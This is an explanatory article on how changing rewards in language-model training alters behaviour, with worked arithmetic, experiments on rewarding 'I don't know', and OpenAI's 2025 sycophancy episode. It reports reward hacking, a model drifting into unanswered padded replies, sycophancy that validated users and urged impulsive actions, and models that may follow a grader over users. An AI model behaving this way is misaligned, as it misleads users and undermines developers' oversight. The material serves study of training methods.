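# Changing the reward to change a model's behaviour: how well it works and where it falls short

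## How a reward changes what a model does

In machine learning, a reward is a number that a training program assigns to something a model has done. Depending on that number, training makes the behaviour more or less likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use rewards to shape how a model answers once it can produce fluent text. When a finished model flatters its users, invents facts or cheats on programming tasks, an obvious fix is to change the reward so that the fault scores lower and its opposite scores higher, then train the model again.

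Changing the reward often fixes a fault only in part. The fault may lessen but persist, be replaced by a different one, or come back later. Some writers compare changing a model's reward to reforming the incentives in a human institution, where people also respond to what the rules reward. Judging the fix or the comparison requires some understanding of how a numerical reward changes behaviour, and the mechanism is simple enough to work through by hand.

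### Where rewards enter training

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Everything after that is post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and these are graded with a reward. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain that this stage is needed because often the only feedback available is a late verdict on a whole answer, such as a pass or fail from a set of code tests.

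The reward can come from several sources. One is a reward model, a second model that scores answers. To make one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, have people or another AI system mark the better answer in each pair, and train the reward model to score that answer higher. Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the answer. The program compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the code, and returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Developers can also ask a strong language model to grade answers and use its grades directly, although Yang and colleagues warn that such models tend to favour longer answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal.

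Penalties are usually added to one of these rewards. ThinkPrune, a method in the survey by Yang and colleagues, gives a reward of zero to any answer over a length limit and lowers the limit each round. Another method, DAPO, subtracts more from the reward the further an answer exceeds its limit.

Commercial training combines many reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the responses, and agreement with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and says that the relative weights shape the result. "Changing the reward" can therefore mean retraining a reward model on new comparisons, rewriting a checking program, adding a penalty, removing a signal or changing the weights. Even adding a signal that looks harmless changes the relative influence of all the others.

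### One training step

A model can be treated as a policy, which is a set of probabilities over what it might do or say in each situation. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In a training step, the program samples a batch of rollouts, scores each one and subtracts the batch's average score. The result is the rollout's advantage, which is positive if the rollout scored above average and negative if it scored below. The program then applies the policy gradient, a rule for adjusting the model's weights so that above-average rollouts become more probable and below-average ones less so.

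Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the dominant algorithm for checkable rewards, according to Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It compares each answer's reward with the average reward for several answers to the same prompt. If two of eight answers earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the successes have an advantage of 0.75 and the failures −0.25 (GRPO then usually rescales these). If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the comparison produces no change in the model.

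The exact size of the change is easiest to see with one prompt and a short list of possible answers. Each answer has a score, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each logit, then divide by the total. For this case Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the rule

change in logit *i* = step size × probability of *i* × (reward of *i* − average reward)

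where the average is the reward the policy earns at its current probabilities, and the step size is a constant that the developers choose.

Suppose a user shows a model a weak business plan. The model flatters with probability 0.7 and gives candid criticism with probability 0.3. Flattery used to earn the reward, but the developers change it so that candour earns 1 and flattery earns 0. The average reward is now 0.3. With a step size of 1, the logit for flattery changes by 0.7 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.21, and the logit for candour by 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.21. After the softmax, the new logits give flattery a probability of about 0.605.

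The first step moves the model in the right direction, but it still flatters 86% as often as before. A second step lowers the probability of flattery to about 0.49. Mei and colleagues prove that the rule, repeated with exact gradients, converges on the answer with the highest reward, though the speed depends on how probable that answer is during training.

Real training uses sampled answers rather than both answers in their exact proportions. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives the update for a single sampled answer. In the business-plan example, a flattering sample moves each logit by 0.09 and a candid one moves each by 0.49. The average over many samples is still 0.21, but 70% of the correction comes from the 30% of samples in which the model gives the candid answer the developers want. An answer that the model never samples gets no such direct push.

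Li also shows that the changes to the logits always add up to zero. With only two answers, one flattering and one candid, this is harmless, because lowering the flattering answer's logit raises the candid answer's by the same amount. With more answers, penalising a single sample raises the logits of all the others, and raises the most likely of them the most, whether or not it is a good answer.

The short list of answers is a simplification. A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3) and computes them all from the same weights, so training cannot reduce flattery about business plans without affecting anything else. In the standard set-up that Yang and colleagues describe, the model receives a single reward at the end of the answer, and every token shares the credit or blame whether or not it deserved it. Some developers use process reward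 models, which grade each step of a solution, but good step-by-step labels are expensive.

### The penalty for moving too far

A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, and its scores are least reliable for answers unlike those in the set. Training will still steer the model towards such answers if they score well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how unrestrained optimisation can leave a model producing only a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

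The usual guard is a penalty on distance from the starting model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The training program keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, often the one that came out of SFT, and maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the model in the region where the reward model's scores mean something and where its language is still sound.

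The penalty holds back wanted corrections as well as harmful departures. Under this objective, the best policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by *e* to the power of (reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman calculates that when the reward is either 1 or 0, the optimal policy raises the odds of a rewarded answer by a factor of *e* to the power of 1/β.

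In the business plan example, the odds of candour start at 3 to 7. With β set to 1, multiplying those odds by 2.72 gives candour a probability of 0.54. Flattery stays at 0.46 however long training runs, because complete candour would add 0.7 to the average reward but incur a penalty of 1.2. The earlier shortfall, at 0.605, came from stopping after one step, and more steps would have reduced it. The table applies the same formula to other penalty weights and to a model that starts out candid only 1% of the time.

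| Penalty weight β | Highest rate of candour from a start of 30% | Highest rate of candour from a start of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.6% |

The same value of β nearly eliminates the fault in one model but leaves it in 40% of another model's answers. Developers who reuse β from an earlier project may therefore get a much weaker correction than they expect.

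They can lower β, but the model's output may then lose variety. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that writes strings of three symbols, where a string earns 1 if its first and last symbols match. Nine strings qualify. Each symbol the model writes can depend only on the one before it, so the model cannot represent the ideal policy, which would spread its probability over all nine. At β = 0.1 it put 97% of its probability on a single string, which brought the reward close to perfect but removed nearly all the variety. The argument that larger models collapse for the same reason is qualitative, but several groups have observed a loss of variety after training on checkable rewards.

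Developers have recently moved away from the penalty, at least where a program checks the answers. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, notes that the 2026 recipes for two prominent Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave it out. In a recipe for training agents that Lambert helped to develop, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero. Checkable rewards are much harder to exploit than reward models, so there is less exploitation to guard against. The ceiling in the table therefore applies only to some training runs. Even without the penalty, a model's drift is limited. Lambert cites experiments in which many policies would solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tended to settle on ones close to the original model. The experimenters traced this to the model learning from its own samples.

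### Proxy and true reward

The reward that the program computes during training is called a proxy reward, and it seldom measures exactly what the developers want. For example, a thumbs-up is a proxy for a helpful answer, but users may also give one to an answer that merely pleased them. The true reward measures what the developers want. It is usually unavailable during training, so researchers use it, if they have it at all, to check results afterwards.

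Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted. In a well-known case that Yang and colleagues retell, designers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for picking up items along the course as well as for winning. The agent learned to circle in a small area, repeatedly collecting the same items, and never finished the race. The training worked correctly, since circling scored above average and the policy gradient therefore made it more probable.

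A developer who corrects a model by changing its reward is nearly always replacing one proxy with another. The policy gradient then reinforces whatever scores well on the new proxy, including behaviour the developer did not foresee. Yang and colleagues make the related point that each extra term added to a reward to encourage a good habit gives the policy one more thing to exploit. Such terms can still be worth adding, because a model can take very long to learn from only a pass or fail at the end.

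### Whether a model "gets" its reward

In standard reinforcement learning, a separate program computes the reward after the model acts and uses it to alter the model's weights. The model never receives the reward as something to enjoy or work for. *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, an essay from the AI alignment community, therefore argues that it is wrong to compare this process to training a dog with biscuits, where the dog sits again because it likes biscuits. The essay compares it instead to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. The breeder eventually has dogs that sit on command without ever having given one a biscuit.

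The breeding comparison is also inexact, since the policy gradient adjusts one set of weights and does not pick survivors from a population. But reward does select which behaviour grows stronger, including whatever accompanied success. The essay's example is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right. Both "go to the coin" and "go right" had fitted the reward perfectly during training, so the reward could not distinguish between them.

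Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), on which that essay builds, concludes that a trained agent will not generally come to value reward for its own sake. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever reliably accompanies it, such as finishing the task. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced creatures that care about many other things.

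A new reward does not change training if it gives the same scores as the old one. A short dialogue between Lang, Pope and Grietzer illustrates this with an imagined agent that earns reward for winning a board game in which only friendly players ever win. If the designers change the reward from "win" to "win and be nice", every game still gets the same score, so training proceeds exactly as before. What gets reinforced depends on the reward, the environment and the behaviour the agent happens to try, not on what the reward is called.

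Researchers disagree about how far Turner's argument applies. He limited it to policy-gradient methods of the kind described here, and said he had not analysed what happens when the agent is a pre-trained language model. Such a model has already learned from a great deal of text about rewards, graders and tests before its first rollout. Reasoning such as "the grader will probably like this" can therefore appear in its rollouts, and if that reasoning leads to high scores, training will strengthen it. The model would then behave much as if it were seeking reward, even though it never receives any.

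OpenAI has designed a test of whether a model follows what it believes its grader rewards. Researchers train the model on invented documents until it has learned that the grader rewards, for instance, a particular programming style. They then make this conflict with the stated wishes of the user, or of OpenAI's leadership, and observe which the model follows. Without the conflict, a shift towards that style would be weak evidence, since the model might have inferred that users like it too.

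A new reward has no immediate effect on a model, whereas an employee can change course as soon as they read about a new bonus scheme. A model in training has to produce the better behaviour, by chance or from habit, before the reward can strengthen it.

### Four questions to ask of a changed reward

A new reward won't change a model's behaviour if it ranks the model's actual rollouts just as the old one did, as in the board game. If behaviour does change, it may not change in the intended way, because the policy gradient pushes towards a higher proxy reward. Only a separate measurement can show whether the true reward also rose.

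The residual rate is how much of the fault is left. A report that a fault "fell significantly" does not include it. In the business-plan example, the residual rate was 0.605 after one step and 0.46 at best under a strong KL penalty.

A correction may not last, and its effects may not stay limited to the behaviour the developers targeted. Penalising one fault may cause displacement, in which another unwanted behaviour that the penalty doesn't cover takes its place. There may also be spillover, in which a rewarded behaviour appears in situations where it was never rewarded, because the same weights produce every answer. A correction can also come too late. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI describes removing a reward signal that had encouraged its models to mention goblins, but the habit reappeared in GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause.

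## Rewarding "I don't know": a correction that can be measured

When a language model does not know an answer, it often invents a plausible but false one, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

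This fault is useful for studying changed rewards because researchers can count how often it occurs. They ask the model questions whose answers they know and sort each reply as right, wrong or an abstention ("I don't know"). Then they change the reward, retrain the model and count again. These experiments are the clearest evidence that changing the reward can change behaviour as intended, and they also show how many right answers the model loses as a result.

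### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Some hallucinations begin in pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

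Post-training could then teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the model to guess instead, because most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so a model gets the highest average score by always guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. The tenth used a graded scale, on which an honest "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing invented facts.

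Developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, and the programs that check answers during reinforcement learning usually score them the way benchmarks do. The benchmark scores themselves are not rewards, since they never enter the policy gradient. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, which shows that the model's confidence matched how often it was right after pre-training, but matched less well after reinforcement learning.

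The proposed remedy is to change how existing benchmarks score answers, which would change the field's habits as much as any one model's training. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than *t* confident, where *t* might be 75%. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Some national exams, including several in India, have used similar penalties, which candidates know about beforehand.

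Kalai and colleagues want the question to include the penalty because, without it, a model has to use one level of caution for every test, which will be too low for some and too high for others. With the penalty included, the same model can adjust its caution, and testers can check whether it does by comparing its error rates at different values of *t*.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

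The same reasoning gives a rule for any reward that scores abstention separately. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *c* and an abstention earns *r*. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) from answering. That is at least as good as abstaining when

*p* ≥ (*r* + *c*)/(1 + *c*)

If *c* and *r* are both zero, as on most benchmarks, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, an abstention reward of −0.25 puts the threshold at 0.375, and a reward of 0.3 puts it at 0.65. A developer can therefore set how cautious the model should be by choosing *r*.

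With *r* = 0 and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), the threshold works out at exactly *t*, which is why Kalai and colleagues chose that penalty. A 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9 and a 75% threshold a penalty of 3. (Their paper gives 2 for the 75% case, which appears to be a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

The formula describes the policy that would earn the most reward, but training may not find it. To follow the threshold, a model needs some internal signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. It also has to say "I don't know" sometimes during training, or there will be no abstentions to reinforce.

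### Moving the threshold in two small models

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 3 (4 billion), on about 8,000 questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to each question's four options. Right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1, and the researchers tried a range of rewards for "I don't know".

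| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Both models abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose. At a reward of −0.5, the results match the formula exactly. The threshold there is 25%, which is the accuracy of a blind guess among four options, so a model should never abstain, and neither did. But the test set had only about 100 questions, so any one percentage could be off by about ten points.

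At the highest abstention reward, 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27% to 10%, but its right answers also fell by 17 points. On balance, it had been getting the extra questions it declined right about half the time. That is below the 65% threshold, so it should decline them. The lost accuracy therefore followed from the researchers' choice of 0.3, and a developer who finds the loss too large can choose a lower reward.

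Granite was much harder to control. It went from abstaining on 7% of questions to 78% and then to all of them. At *r* = 0.3, it earned 0.3 on every question without answering any. The more selective behaviour it had learned at *r* = 0 would have earned only about 0.32 under the same reward. For a weak model, a reward meant to encourage caution can therefore give a useless policy almost as much reward as a good one.

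The results were weaker on open-ended maths problems, where the model has no list of options to pick from. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" to 0.03% of these problems. GRPO sampled eight attempts at each problem, so about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite still never abstained. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 34%, but only because it had got better at maths.

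Jha and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to abstain. They replaced a random 30% of the example answers with "I don't know" and then ran reinforcement learning, this time with an abstention reward of −0.5. Granite now got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They describe this as half the errors of the untrained model, with accuracy about ten points lower. The result looks much worse next to the model trained by reward alone, because the extra step lowered the share of right answers by 31 points and the share of wrong ones by only 8.

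With another version of the fine-tuning step, changing the reward barely affected how often the model abstained. Jha and colleagues taught Granite to abstain on the medical questions it had got wrong, then varied the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.1. The abstention rate stayed between 4% and 8%.

### A larger test of the same idea

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar reward on larger models and more questions. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They also trained the same models with a reward that gave abstentions −1, so the two runs differed only in how they scored "I don't know".

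Under the three-valued reward, GRPO applies the 50% threshold to each question separately. The average reward in a group is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. An abstention scores 0, so it is above average when wrong answers outnumber right ones and below average when right answers outnumber wrong ones. Training therefore strengthens abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and weakens it on those it usually gets right, without anyone labelling the questions. Under the comparison reward, an abstention and an invented answer always score the same, so training favours neither.

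Wei and colleagues trained on a single benchmark of factual questions, CRAG, and tested on it and three others. The table gives averages over all four for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which was given retrieved documents with each question.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstention scored as a wrong answer | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
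| Abstention scored 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Scoring abstention at 0 reduced right answers by about 8 points and wrong answers by 29. This is a much better trade-off than on the medical questions, where Qwen lost one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. The model was still more accurate than before training, so the loss is only relative to the other reward.

The trade-off was worse when the models had to rely on memory. Without documents, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters answered 18.6% of questions correctly under the three-valued reward, about a third fewer than the 28.6% under the comparison reward. Its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%. On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several facts in sequence, right answers fell from 7.9% before any training to 3.6%.

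The Llama model trained with the three-valued reward still invented some answers when abstaining was clearly the better choice. Wei and colleagues picked out difficult questions that almost none of the methods they tried could answer. The model abstained on 84.5% of them and invented answers to the other 15.5%.

They also varied the reward for abstaining. On CRAG, the model answered 26.9% of the questions wrongly with a reward of −0.5, 19.4% with a reward of 0 and 15.8% with a reward of 0.5. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 lifts the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%. The model had been right about 63% of the time on the additional questions it declined, which is between the two thresholds, as the formula implies. The fit is looser at lower rewards. The model had been right only about 13% of the time on the questions it stopped answering between −0.5 and 0. That is below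 the 25% threshold for a reward of −0.5, so at that reward it had still been guessing on many questions it should have declined.

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best abstention reward, but this depends on their main measure, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is the same as the reward with *r* = 0. They also consider a measure that gives abstentions half a point, on which the model trained with *r* = 0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. Choosing *r* means deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which depends on what people will use the model for.

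The Llama model trained with the three-valued reward rarely abstained on an unrelated subject, school-level maths. It declined only 2.7% of the problems and got slightly more right than before. Wei and colleagues also trained a version by imitation, with "I don't know" as the example answer to every question the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. That version declined 91.3% of the maths problems, so in this comparison changing the reward targeted the correction much better than showing the model examples of abstaining.

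### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that abstains withholds its best guess, which may have been useful. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had their model answer every question and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. They rewarded the accuracy of that estimate as well as the answer.

To grade the estimate they used the Brier score, a measure that forecasters use. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and squares the difference between that number and the stated probability. The whole reward is

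correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 if given with 90% confidence but only −0.01 if given with 10% confidence, so the penalty for being wrong is small when the model's stated confidence is low.

Overstating confidence lowers the expected reward. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model claims to be certain, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, which averages 0.20. If it says 60%, it averages 0.36. In general, if an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model does best by stating *p*, which earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

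The correctness term prevents one form of reward hacking. If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward removes this incentive, but that some other measures of calibration would not. The logarithmic score, for example, has no upper limit on its penalties, so a wrong answer can be the better option.

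The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from some questions so that the model would sometimes have reason to be unsure. They then sorted its answers into ten groups by stated confidence and took the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 0.37 with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively.

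The new method also asked the model to reason about its uncertainty before giving a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instruction to the model with the ordinary reward, its gap fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the reasoning from the model with the new reward, its gap rose to 0.09.

The improvement carried over only partly to six other sets of questions. There, the improved model's confidence was off by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 for the model trained with the ordinary reward, which had become more overconfident. The improved model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

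This approach avoids most of the loss in accuracy because it lets the reader decide which answers to accept. Someone consulting the model about a medicine can reject any answer with a stated confidence below 95%, while someone playing a quiz can accept anything above 30%. A reader who ignores the stated confidence gets about as many wrong answers as before.

### A reward that took no account of the answer

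The rewards in these experiments all depended on whether the answer was right, but the one in *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) did not. Sahoo and Shenk trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. They instructed the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward was the same whether it did or not.

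The reward rose throughout training, but the model became nearly useless. On 320 new questions, its accuracy fell from 0.500, the same as tossing a coin, to 0.072. It gave an answer in the required form 90% of the time before training and 11% of the time afterwards. A right answer, a wrong answer and no answer all earned the same reward, so answering did not increase it.

It is less clear that the model learned to stall. The training program cut off every reply at 256 tokens, but the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Replies grew from 136 tokens early in training to around 250, and the answer was supposed to come last, so many answers may have been missing because the reply was cut off first. Sahoo and Shenk called the collapse strategic in an earlier abstract, but their full paper leaves both explanations open and suggests a rerun with a higher limit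 to distinguish them. They also trained only one model, once.

Under either explanation, the model was following a reward that gave no credit for answering. Sahoo and Shenk estimate how large that credit would need to be, which is useful for anyone adding a new term to an existing reward. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on their measure of style, while the long replies late in training averaged about 1.0. A right answer would therefore have to earn more than about 2 points for a short, correct reply to outscore a long one with no right answer. A smaller bonus would encourage the model to add the right answer to a long reply, but not to give the answer alone. Asking for the answer at the start of the reply would be an easier improvement, because the length limit could not then cut it off.

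### How much of a fall comes from the reward

A developer who reports fewer hallucinations may have changed several things at once. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of one such result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations in Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The paper comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks.

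Prasad and colleagues' system uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's writing and estimates whether each is false. When they flag a claim, the system prompts the model to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes grade the withdrawals and corrections, and those grades are the reward. The grading probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model so that the model in training could not raise its grades by changing its internal activity.

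The 58% reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Share of the original hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims unaided | 10% |
| Corrections placed in the text made later claims more accurate | 35% |
| Corrections repaired the flagged claims themselves | 13% |

The changed policy, used without the probes, accounts for 10 points of the 58-point fall, or about a sixth. Training also improved the corrections, so the reward contributed to the other two rows, but much of the benefit needed no training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that placing corrections in the text cut hallucinations by 24.9% through their effect on later claims, even when the untrained model wrote the corrections.

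The 10% figure shouldn't be taken as the most a changed reward could achieve, because the reward graded how well the model repaired claims that the probes had flagged and never directly graded the accuracy of its first draft. The improvement in the first draft was a welcome side effect. The model averaged 63.4 factual claims per reply after training and 63.6 before, so it didn't improve by saying less.

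Even in the complete system, the probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those and withdrew 36%, so it dealt properly with about a third of all its false claims.

### Where leading models stand

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with the AA-Omniscience test. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

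The firm counts only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and reports how often it guessed on those instead of abstaining. So the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Suppose one model gets 90 questions out of 100 right and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10. Its rate is 60%. A second model that gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 60 has a rate of 10%, although it gave the same number of wrong answers.

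On the same measure, the Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained would have fallen from 85% to 45% on CRAG with retrieved documents. The questions are different, so those numbers aren't directly comparable with the commercial ones, but they show that changing the reward can shift the measure by tens of points.

The Artificial Analysis figures don't show that Google has the better reward. The companies' models also differ in their pre-training data, their size, how long they reason before answering and every other part of their post-training, and any of these could affect how often a model guesses. Wei and colleagues could credit their result to the reward because they trained the same model twice and changed only the score for "I don't know".

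## Side effects in deployed models: flattery and goblins

The experiments on abstention used questions with known answers, but a company updating a commercial chatbot can only measure the faults it has thought to test for. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which its rewards changed ChatGPT's behaviour in ways nobody intended. In April 2025 an update made the chatbot flatter its users, and in the following months its models started mentioning goblins.

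### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing an updated version on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Their investigation for The New York Times draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. On 2 May, OpenAI described effects more serious than flattery: the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

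OpenAI develops and tests many small adjustments to a model separately, then combines them in a single update. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among others. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually points to a real fault, but the clicks can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

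### How an added signal can outweigh the main one

An invented example, again about a weak business plan, shows how this could happen. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. The signal from user feedback gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the feedback signal a weight of *w*, the total rewards are

candid answer: 0.8 + 0.4*w*

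flattering answer: 0.5 + 0.9*w*

The candid answer outscores the flattering one by 0.3 − 0.5*w*, so flattery scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.6. The main signal still scores the candid answer higher by the same margin, but the feedback signal now outweighs it.

The table shows the totals for several weights. The last column applies the formula for the KL penalty, with β set to 0.1, to a model that starts out flattering half the time. The KL penalty reduces the reward as a model moves away from the starting model.

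| Feedback weight *w* | Candid answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | Rate of flattery under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 62% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 88% |

With the penalty, flattery becomes much more common well before it earns a higher reward than candour. At a weight of 0.5, candour still earns more, but the rate of flattery has risen from 5% to 38%. Without the penalty, the best policy would be entirely candid at 0.5 and entirely flattering at 0.7.

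Similar arithmetic explains why testing adjustments one at a time can mislead. Suppose two adjustments each take 0.2 off candour's original lead of 0.3. Either one alone leaves candour ahead by 0.1, but both together put flattery ahead by 0.1. OpenAI's early assessment was similar, in that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

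OpenAI's accounts leave the exact cause uncertain. The company doesn't say how much weight each reward signal had, and it hedges its diagnosis with "may have" and "we believe". It also describes the thumbs feedback in two ways. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents such feedback as a normal part of training and attributes the problem to the update's focus on short-term feedback. The account of 2 May describes the thumbs feedback as an additional reward signal that the update introduced. These descriptions could both be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in some other way. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said more definitely that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

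Unlike Wei and colleagues, OpenAI does not report training a second model without the changed reward for comparison. Its account is good evidence of what the company changed and what its staff concluded, but other developers can't use it to work out how much of the flattery came from the clicks and how much from the other changes.

### Why the tests did not catch it

OpenAI ran several kinds of test before the release. Its offline evaluations, which give a model fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's, also looked good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI chose, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

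The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well on it. Catching the fault required a measure that didn't depend on users' approval, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, even though its published rules for model behaviour included avoiding sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

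OpenAI has expert testers talk to each new model before release, a step it informally calls a "vibe check", and some of them reported that this model felt slightly off. According to the company, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By both accounts, OpenAI followed its favourable numbers rather than a few people's negative impressions.

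Without a sycophancy test, OpenAI also had no figure for how much more sycophantic the update had made the model. Complaints made it clear that flattery had increased, and the change was large enough for ordinary users to notice within hours, but the 2 May account doesn't include a figure for how much more often the new version flattered people than the old one.

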